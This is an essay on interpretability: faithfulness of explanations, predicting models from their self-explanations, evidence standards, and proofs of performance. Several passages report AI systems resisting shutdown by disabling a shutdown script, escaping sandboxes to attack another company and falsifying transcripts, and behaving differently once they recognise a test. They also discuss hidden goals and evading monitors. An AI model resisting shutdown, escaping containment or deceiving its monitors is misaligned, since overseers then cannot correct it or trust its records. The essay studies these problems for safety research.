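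An unfaithful explanation can still be useful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust answers with sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, although the highlights have no connection to the model's reasoning. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, therefore treats utility as a third quality, separate from the other two. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that people shouldn't judge faithfulness by how good an explanation seems, because anyone who knew how the model worked wouldn't need the explanation.

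Ayonrinde and Jaburi turn faithfulness into a condition on the model's internal states. Behavioural faithfulness requires only that the explanation and the model give the same outputs. Explanatory faithfulness requires the intermediate steps to match too. If the explanation implies activations s_i at layer i, and the model's actual activations are x_i, then

s_i ≈ x_i at every layer i, for inputs from a chosen distribution

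For the input (1, 1), the exclusive-or network has the state (2, 1), while the transcoder that compares the inputs has the state (0, 0). The transcoder is therefore behaviourally faithful on the four inputs but not explanatorily faithful.

This criterion makes reconstruction one requirement of explanation. It can't be the only one, because a recording of the activations would match them perfectly and explain nothing. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also require explanations to be causal and falsifiable. "Closely match" also needs a measure. Squared error is a poor one, because in the exclusive-or network the reconstruction with the smaller error gave the wrong answers. The match should therefore be close in the respects that affect the behaviour being explained. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that the right precision and the right way to measure it depend on the interpreter's goal.

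Some philosophers would reject the requirement altogether. *Models and mechanisms in psychological explanation* (2020) argues that models of capacities such as object recognition can meet the standards for explanation without describing a mechanism. Within the field, Gauderis and colleagues, including Ayonrinde, doubt that layers are the right units to match. A network can spread one operation over several layers or combine several operations in one layer, so an explanation with the right steps might not line up with the layers. They would instead match the explanation to the parts that carry out the operations, wherever those are in the network. This seems the better version of the requirement, though it depends on finding those parts first.

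### What a description of the state leaves out

Together, these accounts suggest that an explanation of behaviour should add five things to a description of a state: the state's causal role, the steps that follow from it, the range of inputs the explanation covers, why the model did one thing rather than another and, often, how the mechanism arose in training.

The need to state a property's causal role comes from Woodward's account and from the requirement that a model use what it represents. If an explanation omits this role, the property it describes might only correlate with the behaviour, like the transistors in Jonas and Kording's microchip that tracked a pixel's brightness without helping to set it. A characterizing clause differs from an identifying clause in stating this role.

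An explanation must include the steps by which a part affects behaviour, not only the fact that it does. A clinical trial can show that a drug helps people recover without showing how. Similarly, a researcher may know that removing a feature changes a model's answer without knowing which parts of the model use that feature. Craver's account and Marr's middle level both require these steps.

A state belongs to a single run, whereas a behaviour is a pattern over many inputs, so an explanation has to specify the range over which it holds. In Woodward's theory, that range can be wider or narrower. Hooke's law gives a spring's force correctly only up to a certain extension, but it explains the spring's behaviour within that range. The feature for green also had a limited range, since it affected a colour's hexadecimal code but not its name.

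Without the contrast, nobody can tell which of the many active features are relevant. A state description can reasonably omit the contrast and the range, since they arguably belong to the question, but an explanation that omits them is hard to test because it is unclear which result would count against it.

An explanation of behaviour only sometimes needs to include the behaviour's origin in training. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science distinguishes asking how children develop the capacity to recall events, which concerns past causes, from asking how people encode memories of events, which concerns internal ones. A description of the state can't answer a question about development, because different training histories that end in the same weights give the same state. The mistranslated training data explained why Claude Opus 4.6 had a habit of replying to English prompts in Russian,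 but not most of the steps by which it chose the language. Someone who wants to prevent the habit in the next model needs to know where it came from more than how those steps work.

### An expert's wrong answer, explained step by step

Eftekharizadeh's multiple-choice experiments show how much remains to be explained even when the cause of a behaviour is known. On 2,116 questions, three open models usually chose a particular wrong option when a sentence at the start named it as an expert's choice, but chose it about 22% of the time without that sentence.

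Suppose the expert named option C and the model answered C. A researcher might report that the model's state represents the expert's choice. This is almost certainly true, since the letter is in the prompt. But it is presumably just as true when the model chose a different answer from the expert's, so it can't explain why the model followed the expert on this question.

Each model saw every question with and without the sentence, so the experiment's results explain why it chose C more often than it would have otherwise. They don't explain why it followed the expert on some questions and resisted on others, which would require comparing those two groups of questions.

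The sentence clearly has a causal role, but that doesn't show which part of the state transmits its effect. A researcher could test a suspected part by patching it from a run in which the expert names C into a run of the same question in which the expert names B. If the answer changes from B to C, and control patches don't produce the same change, that part helps transmit the effect. Eftekharizadeh's interventions instead tested whether the model uses the expert's choice when it later explains its answer.

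At least two sequences of steps would fit the results so far. The model might copy the letter to the position where it answers, or it might treat the expert's opinion as evidence and rate the content of option C more highly. Replacing the expert with someone who guessed at random should make little difference if the model copies the letter, but should matter if it weighs evidence. Eftekharizadeh tried several kinds of cue and chose the expert because it had the strongest effect, which hints at the second account. But the cues may have differed in other ways, and a model could do some of both.

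The results cover only one wording of the sentence, always placed before the question, and they don't show what happens when two experts disagree. It is also unknown where the behaviour comes from. The models may have learned from ordinary text that experts are usually right, or later training may have rewarded them for agreeing with people. Testing versions of the same model from before and after that later training would help distinguish these possibilities.

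A complete explanation might then be that, on questions with lettered options, certain attention heads copy the expert's letter to the answer position. There, the letter would outweigh the model's own assessment unless that assessment was very confident. Training on agreeable answers would have strengthened those heads. This example is invented, but any part of it could be false even if the others were true, and each part predicts the result of a different experiment.

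### Predicting answers from a model's own explanations

The easiest predictions to check are about how a model will answer new questions. In February 2026, Mayne, Kang and colleagues used such predictions in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* to test models' explanations of their own answers. They reasoned that a faithful explanation should reveal the criteria behind a decision, and so help an observer predict the model's answers to similar questions.

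They tested 18 models, including members of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. The questions had two possible answers and came from seven datasets, on subjects such as heart disease, income, employees leaving their jobs, and whom a car should spare in an unavoidable accident. In each of 7,000 trials, a model answered a question and explained its answer. An observer, which was another language model, then predicted the first model's answer to a second question that differed in at most two details, such as the patient's age. It did this once without the explanation and once with it. Mayne and colleagues averaged the results over five observers and computed

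gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise accuracy from 80% to 86%, for example, the gain is 0.06/0.20, or 30%, because they removed 30% of the errors.

The explanations helped for every model, with gains of 11 to 37% (4 to 11 percentage points in accuracy). The gain varied widely by subject, averaging 43% for diabetes but only 6% for the accident dilemmas. Some of the remaining errors were unavoidable because models don't always give the same answer twice. For Qwen3-32B, even a perfect observer would have reached a gain of only 78%. The actual gain was 36%, so inconsistency accounts for less than half of the shortfall from 100%.

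Between about 6 and 15% of explanations were "highly misleading", meaning that all five observers predicted wrongly after reading them. For example, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women, and explained that it preferred not to intervene. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. In the questions about income, misleading explanations were more common when the second question changed the person's education or occupation, while changes to race, sex or age made no difference. This overall pattern does not suggest that models hide their biases, although cases like the car example might.

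Mayne and colleagues then replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The gains fell by only 2 to 4 percentage points. For the GPT-5 models, the gain was 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with the others. A model's own explanations had this small advantage in all five families, which Mayne and colleagues take as evidence that models have privileged knowledge of themselves. However, explanations from models with no access to the model being explained still provided roughly nine tenths of the benefit. The comparison also omits an observer who has studied thousands of the model's past answers and might learn the same criteria from them.

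### What successful prediction leaves open

This behavioural test compares a text with a model's outputs, without examining its activations. It avoids two of the mistakes Jacovi and Goldberg warn about, because nobody judges how convincing the explanations are and the observer has to predict the model's wrong answers as well as its right ones. But it relies on an assumption they found in many tests of faithfulness, that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. The exclusive-or network and its transcoder are a counterexample, because they give the same outputs on their four inputs but compute them differently. "The answer is 1 when exactly one input is 1" predicts those outputs perfectly but doesn't describe how either model computes them.

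An explanation can therefore pass if it correctly describes a model's criteria but not its mechanism. It might even pass with the wrong criterion, if that criterion closely correlates with the real one across the questions tested. Mayne and colleagues add that their measure is an average, so it gives little assurance about rare, dangerous cases. They also say they don't know whether it would hold for a model with an incentive to hide its reasoning.

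Eftekharizadeh's questions reveal a failure that small changes to ordinary questions could miss. Three of the four models attributed their answer to the expert in at most 1.8% of their explanations, and the fourth did so in 6.4%. An observer relying on the explanations would have no reason to expect a different answer if the expert's sentence were removed. Mayne and colleagues object to tests with planted cues because newer models are less likely to follow the cues, so the tests gradually stop finding anything. Using both kinds of test would help, since each covers changes that the other doesn't.

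### An evidence standard for claims about mechanism

A claim about mechanism has to predict the results of interventions, and in September 2026 Eftekharizadeh proposed a standard for such predictions. If a model explains itself without mentioning an expert's choice, it may not have used that choice in producing the explanation, or it may have used it without saying so. Researchers usually offer three kinds of internal evidence to decide such questions. The standard pairs each kind with a control that removes the identity of the variable, here the option the expert chose, and keeps as much else as possible the same.

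| Evidence | Another possible reason for it | Control |
|---|---|---|
| A few components account for most of the effect | They matter for producing any fluent text | Other components of the same type, layer and general importance |
| Copying activations from the answering run changes the explanation | Any foreign activation would change it | Activations from a run with a different cue, and from neutral text of the same length |
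| A direction predicts the expert's choice, and editing along it has an effect | The information is present but unused | A direction fitted to scrambled labels, or one that matches the activations' geometry |

The evidence for the claim is then only the excess over the control:

specificity = effect of the real intervention − effect of the control

Suppose an edit moves the output by 10 points and a scrambled version of the edit moves it by 7. Only the 3-point difference can count in favour of the claim.

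The standard also limits how researchers may search for a positive result. They must choose where to intervene before seeing the effects of intervening there, and they may analyse the final test data only once. They may not keep increasing the strength of an edit until the text changes. Meeting the standard is necessary but not sufficient for a causal claim, and failing to meet it means only that the claim is "not established". In the three main models, none of the three kinds of evidence met the standard.

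These rules would have caught several of the weak results described earlier, but they mainly test a variable's causal role. A variable could pass every control while the later steps, the range of inputs and the origin remained unknown, and a second explanation could also pass. The scrambled control also requires labels. Eftekharizadeh knew which option the expert had named in every question, but nobody has such labels for whether a model suspects it is being tested.

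### Whether prediction is enough

One might object that we don't need an explanation if we can predict what a model will do. Some philosophers have held that science aims at prediction, and a hospital that could predict a diagnostic model's errors might not care how they arise. An observer trained on millions of a model's past answers could well predict its next ones better than we could from any existing circuit diagram.

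Craver replies that explanations are more useful because they show why a pattern holds and therefore when it will break. Craver cites experiments by Daniel Povinelli in which chimpanzees used a stick to push a peanut out of a clear tube with a trap in its floor. Three of seven learned to insert the stick at the end furthest from the peanut, which kept the peanut out of the trap. When Povinelli turned the tube over, leaving the trap harmless on top, they went on choosing the far end. Their rule had predicted success well, but they didn't seem to know what the trap did.

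Records of a model's answers have the same weakness. In the network with two redundant neurons, A and B, no amount of input-output data would show that removing A alone changes nothing. So someone who plans to edit a model, or to use it in conditions unlike those it was tested in, has good reason to want to know the mechanism. The reply is much weaker when conditions stay the same and nobody intends to change the model.

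It also assumes the explanation is good enough to predict what happens in new conditions. The attribution graph for 36 + 59, for example, didn't predict exactly which wrong answer an intervention would produce. In a fair comparison, one group of people would receive a mechanistic account of a model and another group only a record of its past answers. Both groups would then predict the model's behaviour on unfamiliar prompts and after changes to its internal state.

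## Which uses need a complete explanation, and which can do without one?

An explanation can leave out most of what a model does and still be useful. A researcher who wants ideas about why a model gave a strange answer loses little if a method misses half of the model's features. But someone who has to certify that a model has no hidden goal can't accept that omission, because the missing features could include the ones that represent the goal. Researchers who disagree about whether to pursue full understanding often have different uses in mind.

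### Suggesting hypotheses and watching for known signs

Suggesting hypotheses requires the least complete explanation. A description only has to point to something worth testing, and a wrong one wastes the time spent testing it. Natural language autoencoders get many details wrong, but their descriptions still led Anthropic to its mistranslated training data. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, describes sparse autoencoders (SAEs) as "actually pretty great" at suggesting explanations that nobody expected. SAEs performed worse than linear probes and steering vectors when researchers already knew which concept they wanted.

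A monitor for a known warning sign only has to detect that sign reliably. DeepMind's linear probe detected harmful intent almost perfectly without explaining how the model used that information. Operators need to know a monitor's error rate, because wrongly flagging 1% of a million conversations produces 10,000 false alarms.

In Rob Wiblin's 2025 interview with Nanda, the hope for monitoring is that picking up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time would help, if other techniques fill the gaps. If a monitor misses a detectable concept one time in ten, and the misses are independent, the chance that it misses five uses in a row is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. But if the concept is among the 10% that the monitor can't detect at all, more uses don't make detection more likely.

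### Finding the cause of an incident

An investigator has only one event to explain, so the explanation can leave out the parts of the model that made no difference to that event. The investigator can often check the explanation by changing the suspected cause and seeing whether the event still happens.

Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates – November 2025*, investigated why Claude 3.5 Haiku gives wrong answers to people who seem to mean harm. They wrote 129 two-option questions that the model answered correctly. When they added a sentence suggesting that the user would do something harmful with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about chance. They found that features for detecting harm interacted with a refusal feature to keep certain attention heads from attending to the correct option. Steering against that single feature brought accuracy back to 93%.

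This explains the drop in accuracy well but leaves nearly all of the model unexplained. It doesn't show whether the model withholds information in the same way in longer conversations, where it has more than two letters to choose from.

Some investigations don't need a model's internals. Researchers at Google DeepMind studied why Gemini 2.5 Pro, while solving maths problems in a terminal, sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. The model's written reasoning suggested that it was confused by conflicting instructions to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown. When the researchers stated that shutdown took priority, it always complied. This explanation may not carry over to other models, since the research organisation Palisade found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with that instruction.

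Written reasoning is weaker evidence when a model has a reason to falsify it. In July 2026, AI agents running a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped their sandboxes and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reports that outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research worked from about 1,300 transcripts. METR found that the agents had successfully falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, all on a small scale, and couldn't rule out that it had missed better attempts. METR's investigators couldn't query the main model, and their 91-page report doesn't mention activations or interpretability. Reading the activations might have helped check the transcripts, but nobody has shown that existing tools could have explained an incident involving so many long, connected runs.

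### Predicting behaviour in new situations

Predicting behaviour in new situations requires a more complete explanation, because parts of the model that were inactive before may become important. The explanation of how sparse models close nested lists correctly predicted their mistakes on long lists, because the models were still using the same averaging mechanism. It would not help predict the response to a prompt that activated a different mechanism.

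Google DeepMind's team thinks networks have some readable structure that accounts for the main features of their behaviour, along with "a long tail of increasingly messy and arcane heuristics". If so, a partial explanation should work well on ordinary prompts and become less reliable as prompts become stranger. Researchers can at least test it on a sample of new situations to see how often it fails. That is enough for many purposes, provided a failure does little harm and someone notices it.

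### Ruling out a hidden goal

Researchers can show that a model has a hidden goal by confirming a single example, but to show that it has none, they have to check every place where one could be. A method that explains 99% of a model's computation could still miss a hidden goal, and the omission would barely lower its score on the usual measures of coverage.

Suppose a goal affects a model's answers on one prompt in a million, and a reconstruction that omits the parts of the model responsible for that goal has a loss 10 nats higher on those prompts. This raises the average loss by only 0.00001 nats, so researchers could replace the model with the reconstruction and see almost no difference on ordinary text.

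It would be wrong to conclude that an incomplete search is worthless. A goal that guides complicated plans may well involve many parts of a model, so a search that covers most of them has a fair chance of finding something. Suppose an auditor starts with a 10% suspicion that a model has a hidden goal, and uses a method that finds 90% of such goals and never raises a false alarm. If the search finds nothing, the probability falls to

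(0.10 × 0.10) / (0.10 × 0.10 + 0.90) ≈ 1.1%

It falls to 8.6% with a method that finds only 15% of hidden goals. Auditing agents that used a natural language autoencoder and couldn't see the training data had success rates of up to 15%.

The method's success rate is hard to know. Researchers can measure it on models in which they have planted a goal, but a goal that arose by accident might take a different form. A model might also have learned to hide its goal from the method. With near-complete coverage, researchers would not have to guess how likely the method is to miss the goal.

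### Google DeepMind's turn to proxy tasks

In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explained why Google DeepMind's team had given up complete reverse engineering as its main aim. The researchers were disappointed by their own and others' progress. SAEs left a persistent approximation error, models compensated for ablations, and behaviour that unfolds over many steps and tool calls added complexity. Meanwhile, models had begun to show behaviours that researchers could previously only speculate about, such as recognising that they were being tested.

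The team now starts from a safety problem and chooses a "proxy task", an objective task on today's models that gives feedback on progress on that problem. For example, some researchers can train a model to have a hidden goal, and others can try to find it. The team recommends starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting and probes, and developing new ones only when those fail. It says it learned little from half a year of improving SAE reconstructions because nobody knew what a lower error would allow them to do.

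Its main example is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model showed misaligned behaviour 0% of the time on existing tests, largely because it had become much better at recognising tests. Researchers computed a vector, the difference in activations between a prompt about being tested and one about talking to a real user, and subtracted it while the model ran. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. One pair of prompts was enough to compute the vector, and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) did no better.

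The researchers showed that a reassuring test result was misleading, even though they had a very incomplete understanding of Sonnet 4.5. The DeepMind team notes that the finding could be flawed because the vector might contain concepts related to misalignment and so cause the bad behaviour itself. The team doubts this but considers it important to check. Even if the 8% is accurate for those tests, the model might behave worse elsewhere.

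Critics worry that researchers will optimise for the task and lose sight of understanding. yogesh argues in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* that they should commit to one or the other. The DeepMind team acknowledges the danger. Its example is a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, which would do well on a benchmark but miss strategic deception. The team advises researchers to keep checking whether the task still tracks the real problem. This advice is sensible but hard to follow for hidden goals, because researchers have no correct answers to the real problem to compare with.

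Another reader objected that important discoveries rarely come from aiming for a useful result, and that Newton and Darwin couldn't have foreseen how people would use theirs. The team concedes that undirected research may produce the largest breakthroughs, but replies that too many people already work on it and that ambitious reverse engineering should continue as one bet among several.

### Anthropic's nearer-term priorities

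Anthropic's team announced a similar change on 3 December 2026. Lindsey describes a shift towards work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, alongside basic research on how models think and generalise.

One reason is that reading what models write may become a less effective way to catch problems. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Another is the growing number of real incidents to investigate, including models' attacks on outside computer systems during security tests.

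Anthropic already bases some of its monitors on tools that translate activations into text, but Lindsey doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. That is a reasonable position for monitoring, which can be useful even when the explanation has gaps.

Both laboratories have moved towards uses that current methods can serve, but neither has found an easier way to rule out a hidden goal. In the interview with Wiblin, Nanda said there was no realistic prospect of understanding models well enough to give the robust guarantees some people want.

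### The case for full understanding

Leo Gao, who worked on OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers, defended the ambitious programme in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, four days after DeepMind's announcement. Gao compares partial methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. Each experiment gives a little information, and the resulting picture can be misleading. A proper debugger lets programmers inspect the program as it runs, and often reveals assumptions they didn't know they were making.

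Gao's other main argument resembles Craver's case for explanations but concerns future models. A steering vector that works on Sonnet 4.5 might fail on its successor, and someone who had found the vector by trial and error wouldn't know why.

Gao also disputes the idea that ambitious work lacks feedback. Researchers can already test explanations, for example with causal scrubbing. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest versions of these tests, so researchers use weaker versions and gradually make them harder.

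As evidence of progress, Gao compares the 2022 circuit for completing names in GPT-2 Small with newer circuits in sparse models. The older circuit has more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, and doesn't explain the MLPs. The newer ones explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. The comparison overstates the progress, as Gao partly concedes, because the researchers behind the newer circuits trained new models to be easier to understand. Gao hopes to build an interpretable model as capable as GPT-1 and apply the lessons to an interpretable GPT-2, but accepts that full understanding may be impossible.

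One reader of Gao's post doubted that the goal makes sense, because no person could hold all the detail of a large model in mind. Even a perfect answer to one question, the reader argued, would require showing that nothing elsewhere in the model invalidates it. The reader also asked why the programme should be called ambitious rather than pragmatic if researchers settle for strong but imperfect arguments, but still wanted the work to continue, partly because it might apply better to very different future systems.

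Another reader gave a reason to seek a more complete explanation anyway. If developers train a model against a warning signal, the model may learn to avoid triggering the signal while keeping the behaviour it is meant to detect. Knowing what causes the behaviour might let them correct the cause directly.

In 2025, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott criticised the programme more broadly, arguing that large models may be too complex to compress into an account that a person can grasp, and that years of work had produced little of practical value. They preferred to study a model's higher-level representations directly. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* replies to complaints about practical value with a list of useful results. For example, the discovery of induction heads, which continue repeated patterns, led to better designs for state space models, an alternative to transformers.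 Such results show that interpretability can be useful, but they came from partial findings, so they don't resolve the doubt about whether a person could grasp a complete explanation.

Goodfire's researchers suggest that if most neurons already have readable roles, as Cammarata argues, people can study the network directly, without first untangling it, and use large numbers of AI agents to run the experiments. Cammarata reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters. Goodfire writes in *on optimism for interpretability* that it believes people can engineer understandable frontier systems.

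Someone would still have to show how the neurons combine, though agents could do far more of this work than people. Anyone relying on the agents' conclusions would need a way to check them without repeating all the work, and a mathematical proof would provide one.

### Proving how well a model performs

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, use an explanation to prove that a model's accuracy is at least a certain value. The better the explanation, the closer the proven value should be to the true accuracy and the less computation the proof should need. They write the guarantee as

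average score over all inputs ≥ b, with b = C(weights)

C is a program that calculates b from the weights, and a separate mathematical argument shows that C never gives too high a value for any model. The proof assumes the worst possible behaviour from any part of the computation that the explanation doesn't cover. A poor explanation therefore weakens the guarantee but can't make it false.

The idea was tested on 151 small transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP. The models read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and had to output the largest. They attended more to larger numbers, with each increase of 1 multiplying the attention by about 3.4, and copied whatever they attended to. Their true accuracy averaged 99.92%.

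Running the model on all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs gives its exact accuracy without any explanation. A shorter proof uses the fact that attention takes a weighted average. If the model is right on certain simpler inputs, each with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on the more varied inputs built from them. The shortest useful proofs rely on the whole explanation, including the finding that attention depends almost entirely on how large a number is.

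| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Average proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check only the simpler inputs | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the whole explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |

Using the explanation cut the computation by a factor of about 70 million but lowered the guarantee by 30 percentage points. For proofs of the same type and length, the guarantee tended to be higher in models that fitted the explanation more closely, so it gives some measure of how faithful an explanation is.

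Later work used proofs to compare explanations, which is useful for choosing between two that both seem to fit. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) studied small networks that learned operations such as combining two rearrangements of four or five objects. Its explanation gave tighter guarantees with shorter proofs than earlier accounts of the same networks.

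The standard also penalises descriptions that only record what a network does. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) examines networks that add numbers as on a clock face. Researchers had previously described an MLP in one of these networks by trying every input. The paper points out that this description was as large as what it described, so it compressed nothing. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) accordingly treats compact proofs as a test of both accuracy and simplicity.

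Even a strong guarantee about average accuracy wouldn't rule out hidden behaviour. A model that failed on every input beginning with 7, 7 would fail on only 4,096 of the 16.8 million inputs, or 0.024%, and could still satisfy a guarantee of 99.9% accuracy. To exclude such failures, the proof would have to cover every input, or at least every input of the dangerous kind. It would also need a formal definition of a hidden goal, which is much harder to write than "output the largest number".

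### Why small errors block larger proofs

The worst-case assumption that makes these proofs trustworthy also makes them hard to extend to larger models. In the models that find the largest number, one pattern in the attention calculation was about 620 times as strong as the next, so ignoring the rest caused little error. But when Gross and colleagues simplified the matrices behind that calculation one by one, they had to assume that the small errors combined in the worst way. This made the limit on the error orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the guarantee was worthless.

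More layers make this worse. If each layer can multiply an incoming error by K and adds a new error of size δ, the limit after layer l is

e(l) = K e(l − 1) + δ

With invented values of K = 2 and δ = 0.01, the limit is 0.01 after one layer and about 10,500 after twenty. Many errors may shrink or cancel in a real network, but to use this in a proof, researchers need to explain why it happens. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation a person could understand.

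*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) tries to build proofs automatically from a crosscoder's features, so that researchers wouldn't have to write a new one for each model. It gets meaningful guarantees for single MLP layers but none for a complete model, even though its main test model has only 33 million parameters. Much of the difficulty comes from features that affect the same neuron, because a proof can't treat them separately when the neuron's function is nonlinear.

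Training the crosscoder to avoid such overlaps helps. In ordinary crosscoders, the strongest feature at a neuron supplied on average 30% of the total input strength from all features. The modified training increased this share to as much as 80%, but raised the reconstruction error by 20%. In one layer, keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron preserved 63% of the full reconstruction's performance, compared with 10% for an ordinary crosscoder. A proof would still have to carry a large error into the next layer.

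Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case assumptions with arguments about what typically happens. This could produce useful estimates of average performance in larger models. It would be less useful against a hidden goal, which might affect behaviour only in situations where the typical pattern doesn't hold.
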